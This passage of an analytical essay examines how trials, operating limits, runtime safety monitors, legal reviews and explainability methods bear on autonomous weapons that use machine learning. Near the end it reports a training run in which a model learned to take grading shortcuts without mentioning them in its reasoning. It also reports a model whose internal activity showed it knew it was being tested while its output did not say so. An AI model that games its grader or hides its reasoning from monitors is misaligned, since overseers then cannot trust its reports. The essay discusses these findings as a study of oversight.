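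The lack of a confirmed disaster is therefore not a sign that these weapons are safe, and Libya does not prove that they are dangerous. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are much better documented, probably because the victims were friendly aircrew and the armed forces wanted to know what had gone wrong. Harm to civilians on the other side of a front line is rarely investigated as thoroughly.

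## Whether testing, operating limits and legal review can replace explanation

Armies seldom publish how weapons that use machine learning perform in combat, so they have to approve these weapons mostly based on trials. People who judge weapons by performance believe that enough trials, combined with limits on use, make it unnecessary to understand the software. Statisticians can calculate fairly precisely how many trials are enough, at least under ideal conditions.

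### How many trials it takes

Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks a fraction p of the civilian vehicles it meets, and testers show it n of them. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through all n without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

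p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. Any failure rate above 3/n would have made the run without failures less than 5% likely, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written mainly for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. He warned against treating a run of operations without a complication as proof of safety.

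Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 encounters. The exact number is 2,995, according to the engineering software library "reliability". If the weapon fails once, they need about 4,700 trials. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

Even a test with no failures leaves some doubt. If manufacturers submitted twenty weapons that each failed just over once in 1,000 encounters, about one of them would pass. The failure rate is also per encounter, so the risk on a flight rises with the number of encounters. A munition that wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles and encounters 50 on a flight has about a 5% chance of attacking at least one.

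### Why the trials may count for less

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract, states that the rule holds only for independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Tests of learned weapons can easily break both conditions, and the trials may not resemble the battlefield.

Suppose a recogniser passes all 3,000 of its test trials, 150 of which took place in fog. The upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 across all the trials, but 3 in 150, or 2%, in fog. In a month when 60% of encounters happen in fog, its overall failure rate could be above 1%, more than ten times the bound for the full set of trials.

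*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) calls the expected pattern of use the "operational profile" and says that classifiers need very large samples because there are so many possible images. This seems wrong for an average failure rate, since the number of possible images doesn't appear in the rule of three. Similarly, an opinion poll needs hardly more people in a large country than in a small one. The difficulty is in drawing the trials from the same mix of situations that the weapon will meet. A parcel company can describe that mix for a sorting machine, but a weapon's mix depends partly on the enemy, who has good reason to change it. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, compares peacetime trials of military drones with the testing of self-driving cars, which took place mostly in sunny California and Arizona. According to the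 ICRC, the draft that went to the Geneva talks in August 2026 called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". This is sensible, but testers cannot know from it which variations an enemy will think of.

Dependent trials can make a small test look like a large one. If testers photograph 60 lorries from 50 angles each, they have 3,000 pictures. But if the network gets either all the pictures of a given lorry right or all of them wrong, they have in effect run only 60 trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5% instead of 0.1%.

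Failures can also depend on one another after the weapon enters service. *GURU* (2026) notes that the nuclear industry's main worry about shared causes of failure in digital controls is a software fault common to every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. An army could require two different recognisers to agree before a weapon fires. This would help less if both had been trained on the same images, because they might then have learned the same mistakes.

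Retraining breaks the condition of constant probability. A retrained network is a different program with its own unknown failure rate, so the count of clean trials restarts at zero. An army that updated its software every week and wanted to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 each time would need 156,000 clean trials a year. That may be feasible for a recogniser, because engineers can replay recorded footage through the new version. It is harder for a program that steers, because its choices affect what its sensors pick up next, and old recordings cannot reproduce this effect. Replays are also less useful if engineers train the network on the pictures it got wrong and then test it on the same pictures, because a clean run then shows mainly that the network has learned those pictures.

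### Limits that leave less to predict

Limits on use reduce the number of situations that testers have to sample. To show that a recogniser's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each of ten kinds of terrain and weather, an army needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Confining the weapon to one of them reduces that to about 3,000.

Limits on area and duration also give the weapon fewer chances to make a mistake. If the munition that passes 50 civilian vehicles flies a shorter route and passes only 5, its chance of attacking one falls from about 5% to 0.5%. A limit on target types can make recognition easier, because fewer civilian objects look like a warship than like an army lorry. Under a ban on learning in the field, the weapon still runs the software that passed the trials.

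A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage even if the testers were wrong about everything else. An undiscovered fault could cause a drone with eight missiles to hit eight wrong targets, while a munition with one warhead can hit only one.

States have used limits like these before. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts some weapons that release fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic means to destroy and deactivate itself. According to the ICRC, armies use most of their present autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out, and a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Schraagen describes how operators of the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns,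 which defend ships against incoming missiles, set the speeds and approach angles that will trigger them. The guns will also destroy friendly targets that match these settings.

Only some operating limits can replace an understanding of the software. A commander can cap flight time or the number of shots without knowing anything about how the software works, but to forbid flights over snow, the commander first has to know that its recognition system fails there.

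Technical limits also do not relieve the user of legal duties. The ICRC holds that a feature such as automatic deactivation does not by itself satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions. A crew that sets its munition to shut down after twenty minutes still has to find out who will be in the area during that time.

### A simple program that overrides a learned one

Engineers can also build limits into the machine. In a Simplex design, a learned controller operates the machine while a much simpler program monitors it. If the machine comes close to a boundary, such as a minimum altitude, the program switches control to a fallback controller that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this because testing and mathematical verification cannot cover every situation. This safeguard does not require anyone to know why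 the learned controller flew towards the ground, as long as the monitor detects it in time.

The monitor can be simple enough for engineers to prove some of its properties. The 2026 report *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* describes monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that warned of dangerous changes of mode, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite signal. It proves that the monitors' code matched its specification, but relies on randomised tests for other properties, including that the monitors would not crash. Such a proof does not show that the specification covers every danger.

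The US Air Force's X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter heavily modified for testing flight controls, is the best-documented case of a learned controller flying a full-size aircraft under such protection. In late 2022 the Air Force and DARPA gave AI software control of it. According to The Air Current, a system of "safety trips" dating from the 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the AI programs "completely unproven robots" but said every flight had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

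In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 piloted by a human. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to an Air Force press release (Kohler 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, but the release does not mention how often the automatic trips switched it off.

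These flights are weak evidence of how often the AI would fail by itself. Even if none of the 21 test flights had involved a failure, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about 1 in 7 flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing, so the flights did not all test the same program. The case for safety depended on the safety trips and the pilots, which is why the team could change the software so often.

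Cutting off the controller abruptly can spoil a manoeuvre that was still safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler monitor. It uses a model of the aircraft to calculate what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. Call the smallest safety margin during that manoeuvre h. The monitor then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

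command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh)

Here β sets how sharply the monitor intervenes. When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies freely. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes over.

The team tried this on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 tests over five flights, with pilots who tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and on the right side of a virtual fence. It exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the model. The model also represented the aircraft as a point and left out wind, and the mathematical guarantee applies only as far as the model is accurate.

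The monitor supervised a human in these flights, not an AI, but its calculation is the same for either. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had already paired a related safety filter with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulated X-62A.

Tests of AI on the aircraft have since become more realistic. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticized the X-62A work for not yet involving real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. In missile-evasion tests reported in February 2026, an AI program trained on billions of simulated missions took control in response to a simulated launch, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*. In April 2026, AI software used live infrared data to intercept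 an airborne target, as Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The school also tested rules that stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users, but the Air Force's account does not include their results.

These safeguards protect the aircraft much better than they would protect people on the ground. A monitor can check altitude or position because instruments measure them directly. To check whether a vehicle is a tank or a bus, it would have to recognise vehicles at least as well as the network it supervises, so it would no longer be simple. Monitors for self-driving cars have a similar gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that they mainly prevent collisions and keep the car on drivable ground, and do not check whether a command serves the purpose of the journey.

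A weapon's monitor could still block any shot within 300 metres of a hospital on a list, or any shot at a vehicle that is not transmitting a radar signal. The fallback is also easier than in an aircraft, because a munition can usually hold its fire. But if the weapon is defending a ship from an incoming missile, holding fire endangers the crew.

### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Weapons reviewers use all this evidence to decide whether a weapon is lawful. American reviewers ask whether the weapon's design would cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, a guide for manufacturers, also lists severe damage to the natural environment and foreseeable changes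 in the law as considerations. Reviewers increasingly attach conditions to their approval, such as a limit on where armies may use the weapon. For an autonomous weapon, they must also consider the rules on attacks, because the software helps choose targets.

Legal review can hardly replace explanation, because lawyers depend on what engineers can tell them about how a network behaves. The ICRC goes further and says that a reviewer cannot assess a weapon at all unless it is understandable, predictable and explainable. A reviewer who has only test scores can still judge whether an error rate is acceptable in the tested conditions, but has little basis for judging the weapon in other conditions.

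Software updates complicate legal review. In a Lieber Institute article, the army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough discuss a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the weapon's sensors no longer recognise them, and the army wants to retrain the software within hours. Under US Army rules, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects voids the original legal opinion, and a central office has to issue a new one. The ICRC would require a new review whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. Read strictly, that covers almost any retraining of the target-recognition software.

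The tyre update would need a review even though the weapon's purpose and list of targets would stay the same, because the intended size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. A network that has just been trained on many tanks covered in tyres may learn that tyres mean "tank", and the weapon may begin to attack lorries that carry them. Shaya's radar experiments showed a similar side effect, in which new images of some vehicles made a network worse at recognising others. Before releasing the update, the army would need to repeat its tests on civilian vehicles and add some lorries loaded with tyres.

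McKee and Colclough suggest that the central office could review a base system and let lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications to it. This would save time, but only if those lawyers had engineers and test data at hand. McKee and Colclough also want the Army to define more strictly what counts as a substantial modification. Pump Court Chambers advises manufacturers to supply each update with a log of what changed and evidence that the new version still complies. A clause requiring another review after major modifications was apparently also dropped from the Geneva text.

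Another proposal is to approve a range of changes in advance. *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023) argues that each review would have to cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it might reasonably learn before the next review. A gun could learn to aim ahead of a moving target without another review, because it would be pursuing the same goal more efficiently, but it would need another review if it learned to fire closer to civilians than the reviewers had assumed.

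An army can approve changes that a monitor can restrict. For example, it can approve any new way of flying if a verified program keeps the weapon inside its area, and any new way of aiming if the program blocks shots near listed buildings. It cannot use such a program to ensure that the weapon's recognition software never gets worse at telling buses from troop carriers. Reviewers might also have to examine every copy of the system that has learned separately in the field.

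An army should at least be able to tell whether the weapon it is using is the one its lawyers approved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that records each system's identity and state and periodically rechecks them. A system that underwent an unauthorised learning update would lose its approval. Checking for changes is technically easy when the software is frozen, because engineers can compute a short digital fingerprint of a network's weights that changes if any weight does. Although a matching fingerprint does not show that the software works well, it does confirm that it is the same software.

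### Judging a single strike

Testing and operating limits can probably replace explanation when a captain decides whether to switch on a gun that defends a ship against missiles on the open sea. Testers can sample most of the situations the gun will face, and there are few civilians it could hit by mistake. Neither condition holds in a town, where nobody can list the situations in advance and a rare error may kill civilians.

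Even in favourable settings, a test record cannot justify one particular strike. Suppose 999 in 1,000 of a weapon's attacks hit military vehicles, and a supervisor has a few seconds to stop the next one. The record is an equally good reason to let every attack proceed, including one on a school bus. To identify that case, the supervisor needs information about the vehicle itself. A camera image may be enough, or the supervisor may need to know what the recogniser responded to.

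After a strike on a bus, investigators can use the test results, the operating limits and the legal review to judge whether the commander acted reasonably. Spazian and colleagues say that investigators also need to understand why the system behaved as it did, which even a complete log may not show.

If the network is frozen and the logs include the image, engineers can rerun the image with parts of it altered. They might find, for example, that removing the bus's roof rack makes the score for "tank" drop sharply. They are then using tests to build an explanation. If they cannot find the cause, the army has to either ground every munition that runs the same software or accept that the next bus of that kind may be hit too.

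## How a learning weapon can be made to explain its decisions

Engineers are using an explanation method when they remove the roof rack from an image of a bus and run the image through the system again. Many other methods also change something and check how the output changes. The methods differ in how long they take and which question they help answer. Before a mission, a commander wants to know what the weapon will do. During it, a supervisor wants to know why the weapon has picked a particular vehicle and how likely the identification is to be right. After a mistake, investigators want to know what went wrong.

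### Before the mission

Nobody can understand a recogniser by reading its tens of millions of weights, but engineers can train a simpler program to imitate it. They might run 10,000 recorded scenes through the recogniser and fit a short list of rules to its decisions rather than to the true labels. The rules might be to attack anything with tracks and a hot engine, to attack a wheeled vehicle only if it carries a long tube, and otherwise to hold fire. A commander can read these rules in a minute and notice that the weapon might mistake a crane lorry's boom for a long tube and attack it.

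Engineers then measure how often the stand-in and the network agree. If the two agree on 97% of 10,000 scenes, they still disagree on 300, and those may be the scenes that matter most. A short list of rules captures common behaviour and leaves out rare exceptions. If a network goes wrong only on the 1% of scenes that show lorries in snow, its stand-in could agree with it 99% of the time without containing a rule about snow. Engineers can also fit a stand-in to variations on a single scene. It will usually match the network more closely on those variations, but it doesn't show how the network handles other scenes.

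A commander may also want to ask about particular cases. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for robots that would allow this. A central program turns sensor data into logical statements about the surroundings, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and uses them to choose among plans that people wrote in advance. In the paper's example, a rover inspects drums of nuclear waste, and a safety inspector asks why it can't go to a certain point. The program tries out the instruction to go there without moving the rover, finds that a rule blocks it, and reports that the point is closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go.

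An officer could ask in the same way why a munition can't attack a vehicle on the far side of a river. If the program finds nothing to prevent the attack, the officer learns before launch that someone set the boundary wrongly. These checks cover only the cases someone thinks to ask about. Luckcuck and colleagues had also not yet built the system.

Weapons that learned to steer through reinforcement learning need a different method. Many such programs estimate the total reward they can expect from each action and take the action with the highest total. If engineers train a separate estimate for each kind of reward, they can see what the total consists of. Take a drone that earns 100 points for reaching its target, loses 100 if it is shot down and loses 1 for every second of flight. It can fly along a line of trees or straight across a valley:

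| Part of the expected reward | Along the trees | Across the valley | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the target | +85 | +65 | +20 |
| Being shot down | −10 | −30 | +20 |
| Time | −40 | −25 | −15 |
| Total | +35 | +10 | +25 |

The drone takes the trees because that route's greater safety and higher chance of success outweigh the 15-second delay. The table has no row for people living under the trees, because the designers set no penalty for harming them. A reviewer can notice this omission in the table, which a good test score would have hidden. The figures are only the program's estimates, though. If the simulated enemy was a poor shot, the drone will underestimate its chance of being shot down.

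### During the mission

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affect the recogniser's score. The simplest way to make one is to cover a small patch with grey, run the image again, record how far the score for "tank" falls, and repeat this for every patch. Faster methods reuse the calculus of training. Training works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and a gradient map shows how the score would change if each pixel did:

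importance of pixel i = |∂(score)/∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. Grad-CAM, a popular method, does a similar calculation at a late layer of the network, where the numbers represent patterns larger than single pixels. It then lays the result over the image as a smooth blob.

Heat maps show which parts of an image were important to the network's output, but not which features in those parts it responded to. A bright patch over a vehicle's lower half might mean that the network responded to tracks, to mud or to the shadow underneath.

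Feature attribution assigns a number to each cue instead. One common version uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Consider a recogniser that uses three cues, which engineers can switch on and off separately:

| Cues available | Score for "military vehicle" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Heat | 0.20 |
| Shape | 0.50 |
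| Motion | 0.10 |
| Heat and shape | 0.80 |
| Heat and motion | 0.30 |
| Shape and motion | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.90 |

The three cues together raise the score by 0.80. How much of that is due to heat? By itself, heat adds 0.10, but it adds 0.30 if the recogniser already has the shape. Shapley's solution is to switch the cues on one after another in every possible order and average what each cue adds:

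φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of cue i, n is the number of cues, v is the score, and the sum runs over every set S of the other cues, including the empty set. With three cues, the weight in the first bracket is 1/3 if S contains none or both of the other cues and 1/6 if it contains one of them. So:

heat = ⅓(0.20 − 0.10) + ⅙(0.80 − 0.50) + ⅙(0.30 − 0.10) + ⅓(0.90 − 0.60) ≈ 0.217

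shape = ⅓(0.50 − 0.10) + ⅙(0.80 − 0.20) + ⅙(0.60 − 0.10) + ⅓(0.90 − 0.30) ≈ 0.517

motion = ⅓(0.10 − 0.10) + ⅙(0.30 − 0.20) + ⅙(0.60 − 0.50) + ⅓(0.90 − 0.80) ≈ 0.067

Before rounding, the shares add up to exactly 0.80. An operator can see from them that the score depended mostly on shape. If a tarpaulin covers half of the vehicle on the screen, the operator has good reason to distrust the score.

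The three shares describe how the recogniser arrived at 0.90, but they do not show whether the vehicle is military. A civilian crane lorry with the same outline, heat and motion would get the same eight scores and therefore the same shares, even though 0.90 would be a mistake.

The shares can also depend on what engineers substitute for the heat reading when it is "switched off", such as the average temperature of all vehicles or a temperature typical of moving vehicles with this shape. A score for a cold vehicle in motion may be meaningless, because moving vehicles nearly always have warm engines and the recogniser's training data may contain no exceptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both problems among the weaknesses that researchers should disclose. Calculating the shares exactly takes 8 scores for three cues but more than a million for 20, so programs usually estimate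 the shares from a sample of combinations.

Operators may find it easier to look at matching examples, the training pictures most similar to the current one. The network's late layers turn every picture into a list of numbers, and a program searches for the training pictures with the closest lists. If a lorry in snow brings up five rocket launchers in snow, the operator may suspect that the snow affected the network's decision. The operator has to guess this, because the program does not show how the pictures are alike.

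None of these methods shows how likely the recogniser is to be right. A score of 0.90 is not automatically a 90% chance. Engineers call a recogniser calibrated if about 90% of the vehicles that it scores at 0.90 really are military, and they can rescale the scores until this holds on test data. It may then fail somewhere else. If half of the test vehicles were military, a calibrated score of 0.90 means that the evidence favours "military" by 9 to 1. On a highway where only 1 vehicle in 100 is military, the odds become

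9 × (1/99) = 1/11

so the chance that the vehicle is military is 1 in 12, or about 8%. The display would still read 0.90 unless someone had corrected it for the new mix of traffic.

Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting weights and check whether they agree. Disagreement is a useful sign that a picture is unfamiliar, but agreement is less reassuring if the networks learned from the same pictures. High confidence is also unreliable against an enemy who has found a way to fool the network, as in the games that KataGo lost.

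### After a mistake

Investigators have more time and can work from the event log. In Luckcuck and colleagues' design, all sensor data and decisions pass through the central program, which stores them. If the operator asks why the rover turned away from its next waypoint, the program can reply that the sensors showed an obstacle on the way and that the rover is not allowed to hit obstacles. It can also attach the picture. For a weapon, a log might hold the image, the scores, the software version, the limits the crew set and the time of the command to fire.

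Luckcuck and colleagues' design keeps neural networks out of the high-level decisions and uses them for narrower tasks such as classifying images. In a weapon, those tasks include distinguishing a bus from a tank. The log would not show how the network made that decision, although this is where an explanation is most needed.

Counterfactuals can help to fill this gap. A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision, so it has the form "the vehicle would not have been selected if...". To find one, a program looks for an altered input x′ that is as close as possible to the original x while its score stays below the threshold for firing:

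minimise distance(x, x′), subject to score(x′) < threshold

Suppose the vehicle in the Shapley example was in fact a civilian crane lorry, and the weapon fires at scores of 0.85 and above. Without motion, the score would have been 0.80, so the lorry would not have been selected if it had been standing still. Motion had by far the smallest Shapley share, yet it changed the decision. Both results are correct, because Shapley values divide up the score, whereas a counterfactual concerns the decision that depends on it. Investigators who looked only at the shares might have dismissed motion as irrelevant.

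With raw images, the closest altered input is often useless. It tends to differ from the original only by a faint pattern of pixels that no person would notice, much like the inputs an enemy might search for to fool the weapon. Engineers therefore restrict the search to changes that could happen in practice, such as removing a roof rack or adding fog. The answer then depends on which changes they thought to include.

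### Checking whether a heat map is faithful

A heat map that shows what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test such maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize which label went with which image.

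Randomizing the network's weights changed simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps considerably, as it should, but hardly changed maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. They are misleading because a crisp outline of a tank looks like an excellent explanation for the label "tank".

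In maps produced by a method called Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the label, stopped corresponding to those in the original map almost immediately, a change that someone looking only at the picture would have missed.

Methods have improved since 2018, but some recent ones still do badly on this test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and found that maps from one method, SplitLRP, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) did far better. Across 100 images, its maps from before and after randomisation had a correlation of 0.278, and the regions they selected overlapped by about 4%.

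Whether a method passes the randomisation test can depend on how researchers measure the change in its maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one similarity score for a set of maps was 0.963 after randomisation, which suggests that little had changed. But the overlap between the most important tenth of regions before and after randomisation was 0.109, about what would be expected by chance. A manufacturer could therefore make the same method appear to pass or fail by choosing which score to report.

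A map that passes the test depends on the network's weights, but it may still highlight the wrong parts of the image. Deletion tests check for this by removing regions of the image, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and measuring how quickly the network's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied such tests to seven heat-map methods on a network that classifies breast scans. The tests removed 5% of each image at a time and summarised the network's confidence over the whole process in one number, which is lower for more faithful maps.

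When they blocked the regions inside the network, random order gave 0.512 and the two best methods gave 0.336. When they painted the regions black instead, random order gave 0.355, the best method gave 0.346, and one method did slightly worse than random. Black patches probably looked so unlike the training data that the network's confidence collapsed whichever regions were missing. In an example with a malignant tumour, all the maps made for a specific diagnosis highlighted the tumour, even though their methods' scores varied widely. The study covers a single network that got only 57% of its test scans right, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to weapons, but the warning that a plausible map can come from a low-scoring method probably does.

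Building a larger vision model does not reliably improve its explanations, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

An army could run a deletion test on its own recogniser. If the heat maps highlight gun barrels, engineers can hide the barrel in 1,000 pictures of tanks and see how far the scores fall. If the scores barely fall, but drop sharply when the mud around the tracks is hidden instead, the maps are unfaithful. The engineers should hide things in several ways, since grey squares may confuse the network as much as black patches did in the breast scans. Even then, the result is an average, so a method that is faithful for 95 pictures in 100 can still mislead a supervisor about the vehicle now on the screen.

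According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, researchers can use the randomisation test on any type of explanation if they can measure how similar two explanations are. If a stand-in model or a written explanation stays the same after the network's weights are randomised, it does not reflect what the network learned.

### Explanations in words

A language model could combine all of this into a sentence, such as "tracked vehicle, hot engine, gun barrel visible, score 0.93". If a separate model writes the sentence from the log, investigators can check it against the log, but it will be no more reliable than the scores and heat maps it is based on. Alternatively, the weapon could use a model that examines the scene and writes out its reasoning before it reaches a decision. This text is more likely to reflect the real reasons for the decision, because the model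 bases its decision partly on what it has already written. But the model can also use information that it never writes down.

Google found that training can widen this gap. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that engineers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning in a small training run. A shortcut here means earning a high grade by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests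 that the penalty caused the drop.

An army could easily make the same mistake by deliberately rewarding a targeting model for explanations that reviewers approve of. The model might learn to write about gun barrels while still basing its decisions on mud, and reviewers would think its explanations had improved. Grading the model only on its decisions would be safer, although its written reasoning might still be incomplete.

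Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers are therefore trying to read the network's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two language models together. One describes a list of numbers from inside a network in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must carry. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases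 in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this.

The descriptions can still be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful or even readable descriptions. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings by independent methods. Such descriptions may also leave out a great deal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) found that language models can report on a limited set of their internal representations, while much more processing happens automatically. If target recognition in such a model is part of that automatic processing, asking the model why it saw a tank may not produce the real reason.

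Two leading research groups have moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely. Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. It bases monitoring on tools that translate a network's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of practical problems by December 2025, according to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both groups study large language models. A target recogniser is usually much smaller and does only one job, which may make it easier to analyse, but a full account of its workings is unlikely soon.

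### Designs that people can read from the start

Engineers can build a recogniser that people can read, instead of trying to explain a finished network. An old example is the anti-radar weapon that checks a transmitter's frequency and pulse rate. The rules it follows are the explanation, so the explanation is always faithful to how the weapon decides.

Pictures are harder, because nobody can write down a tank as a list of pixel values. A compromise is to train networks to detect parts that people have names for, and then combine the results with a visible formula:

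score = 0.4 × tracks + 0.4 × turret + 0.2 × gun barrel

If the weapon selects a bus as a target, the supervisor can see that the recogniser reported a turret, check the image and call off the attack. The network that detects turrets is still opaque, but its mistakes are easier to spot than a wrong score for "tank".

Other designs change the network itself. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, an image classifier whose output people can interpret patch by patch. Its heat maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised its weights, so the maps depend on what the network learned.

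Luckcuck and colleagues' central program is readable, and because it makes decisions from explicit logical statements, engineers can also use mathematical methods to check those decisions exhaustively against a rule. For a weapon, they might prove that the program never orders an attack outside a set area as long as its statements about position are true.

The usual objection to readable designs is that they are less accurate. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022), a brief on military uses of explainable AI, calls this trade-off a cardinal problem of the field and reports that simple models had proved hard to apply in the real world. How much accuracy is lost depends on the task. If a weapon has only a few meaningful measurements, such as speed, altitude and radar frequency, a short set of rules may be as accurate as a neural network. With raw images, networks that are free to use any pattern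 are usually more accurate.

But the comparison should use the conditions of the war, not those of the test. Say a readable recogniser gets 96% of vehicles right in all weathers, while an opaque one gets 99% right in clear weather and 60% in snow, and that the testers used no snow. The opaque recogniser wins the test. In a winter when 30% of encounters happen in snow, it gets

0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 60% ≈ 87%

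of vehicles right and does much worse than the readable one. If testers had found the problem, the army could have kept the opaque recogniser and grounded it in snow. Readability is therefore worth most against faults that testing is likely to miss, provided that reviewers who read the rules would actually notice them.

### DARPA's programme and later military work

The best-known attempt to overcome this trade-off is DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2016 to 2021. It was meant to produce systems that people could understand, trust to the right degree and manage effectively, with little loss of accuracy. Its teams worked both on models that are readable from the start and on methods for explaining models that have already been trained.

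The programme's technical results were mostly tools rather than a general solution. Researchers at Oregon State University used its funding to develop the method of explaining a reinforcement learner by splitting up its expected reward. The programme also supported a Boston University team that popularised the deletion test for heat maps. The trade-off remained, since Mohan, writing a year after the programme ended, could not foresee when effective explanations would be available for high-performing systems. Mohan also notes that explanations added to users' mental workload, which could worsen the users' performance.

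DARPA has since funded research on combining neural networks with explicit logical reasoning, an approach broadly similar to Luckcuck and colleagues' design. In 2020 the Swedish Defence Research Agency began a project to help soldiers form a mental model of how an AI system works, help developers find faults before deployment, and help armies obey the laws of war. The same year, the Indian Navy called for papers on explainable AI at sea because commanders might refuse to act on recommendations they didn't trust. In 2022 the US Department of Defense sought explainable models for command decisions in war games, and the British defence ministry made "understanding" one of its principles for military AI.

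Mohan found no public measurements of progress in any of these national efforts, so outsiders cannot tell whether any army has put an explanation method into a weapon, let alone whether the method passed a test as simple as randomising the weights.

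## Whether explanations help operators decide better

A faithful explanation does not necessarily help an operator supervise a weapon. Researchers measure the effect of explanations by asking how far people trust the system, testing whether they can predict what it will do, or counting how many decisions they get right with its help. A good result on one measure is weak evidence of good results on the others. Trust is the easiest to measure, because a questionnaire is enough, but it is probably the least useful. An operator who trusts a recogniser more after seeing its heat maps may approve more strikes on buses that it has misidentified as targets.

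### Understanding a program without predicting it

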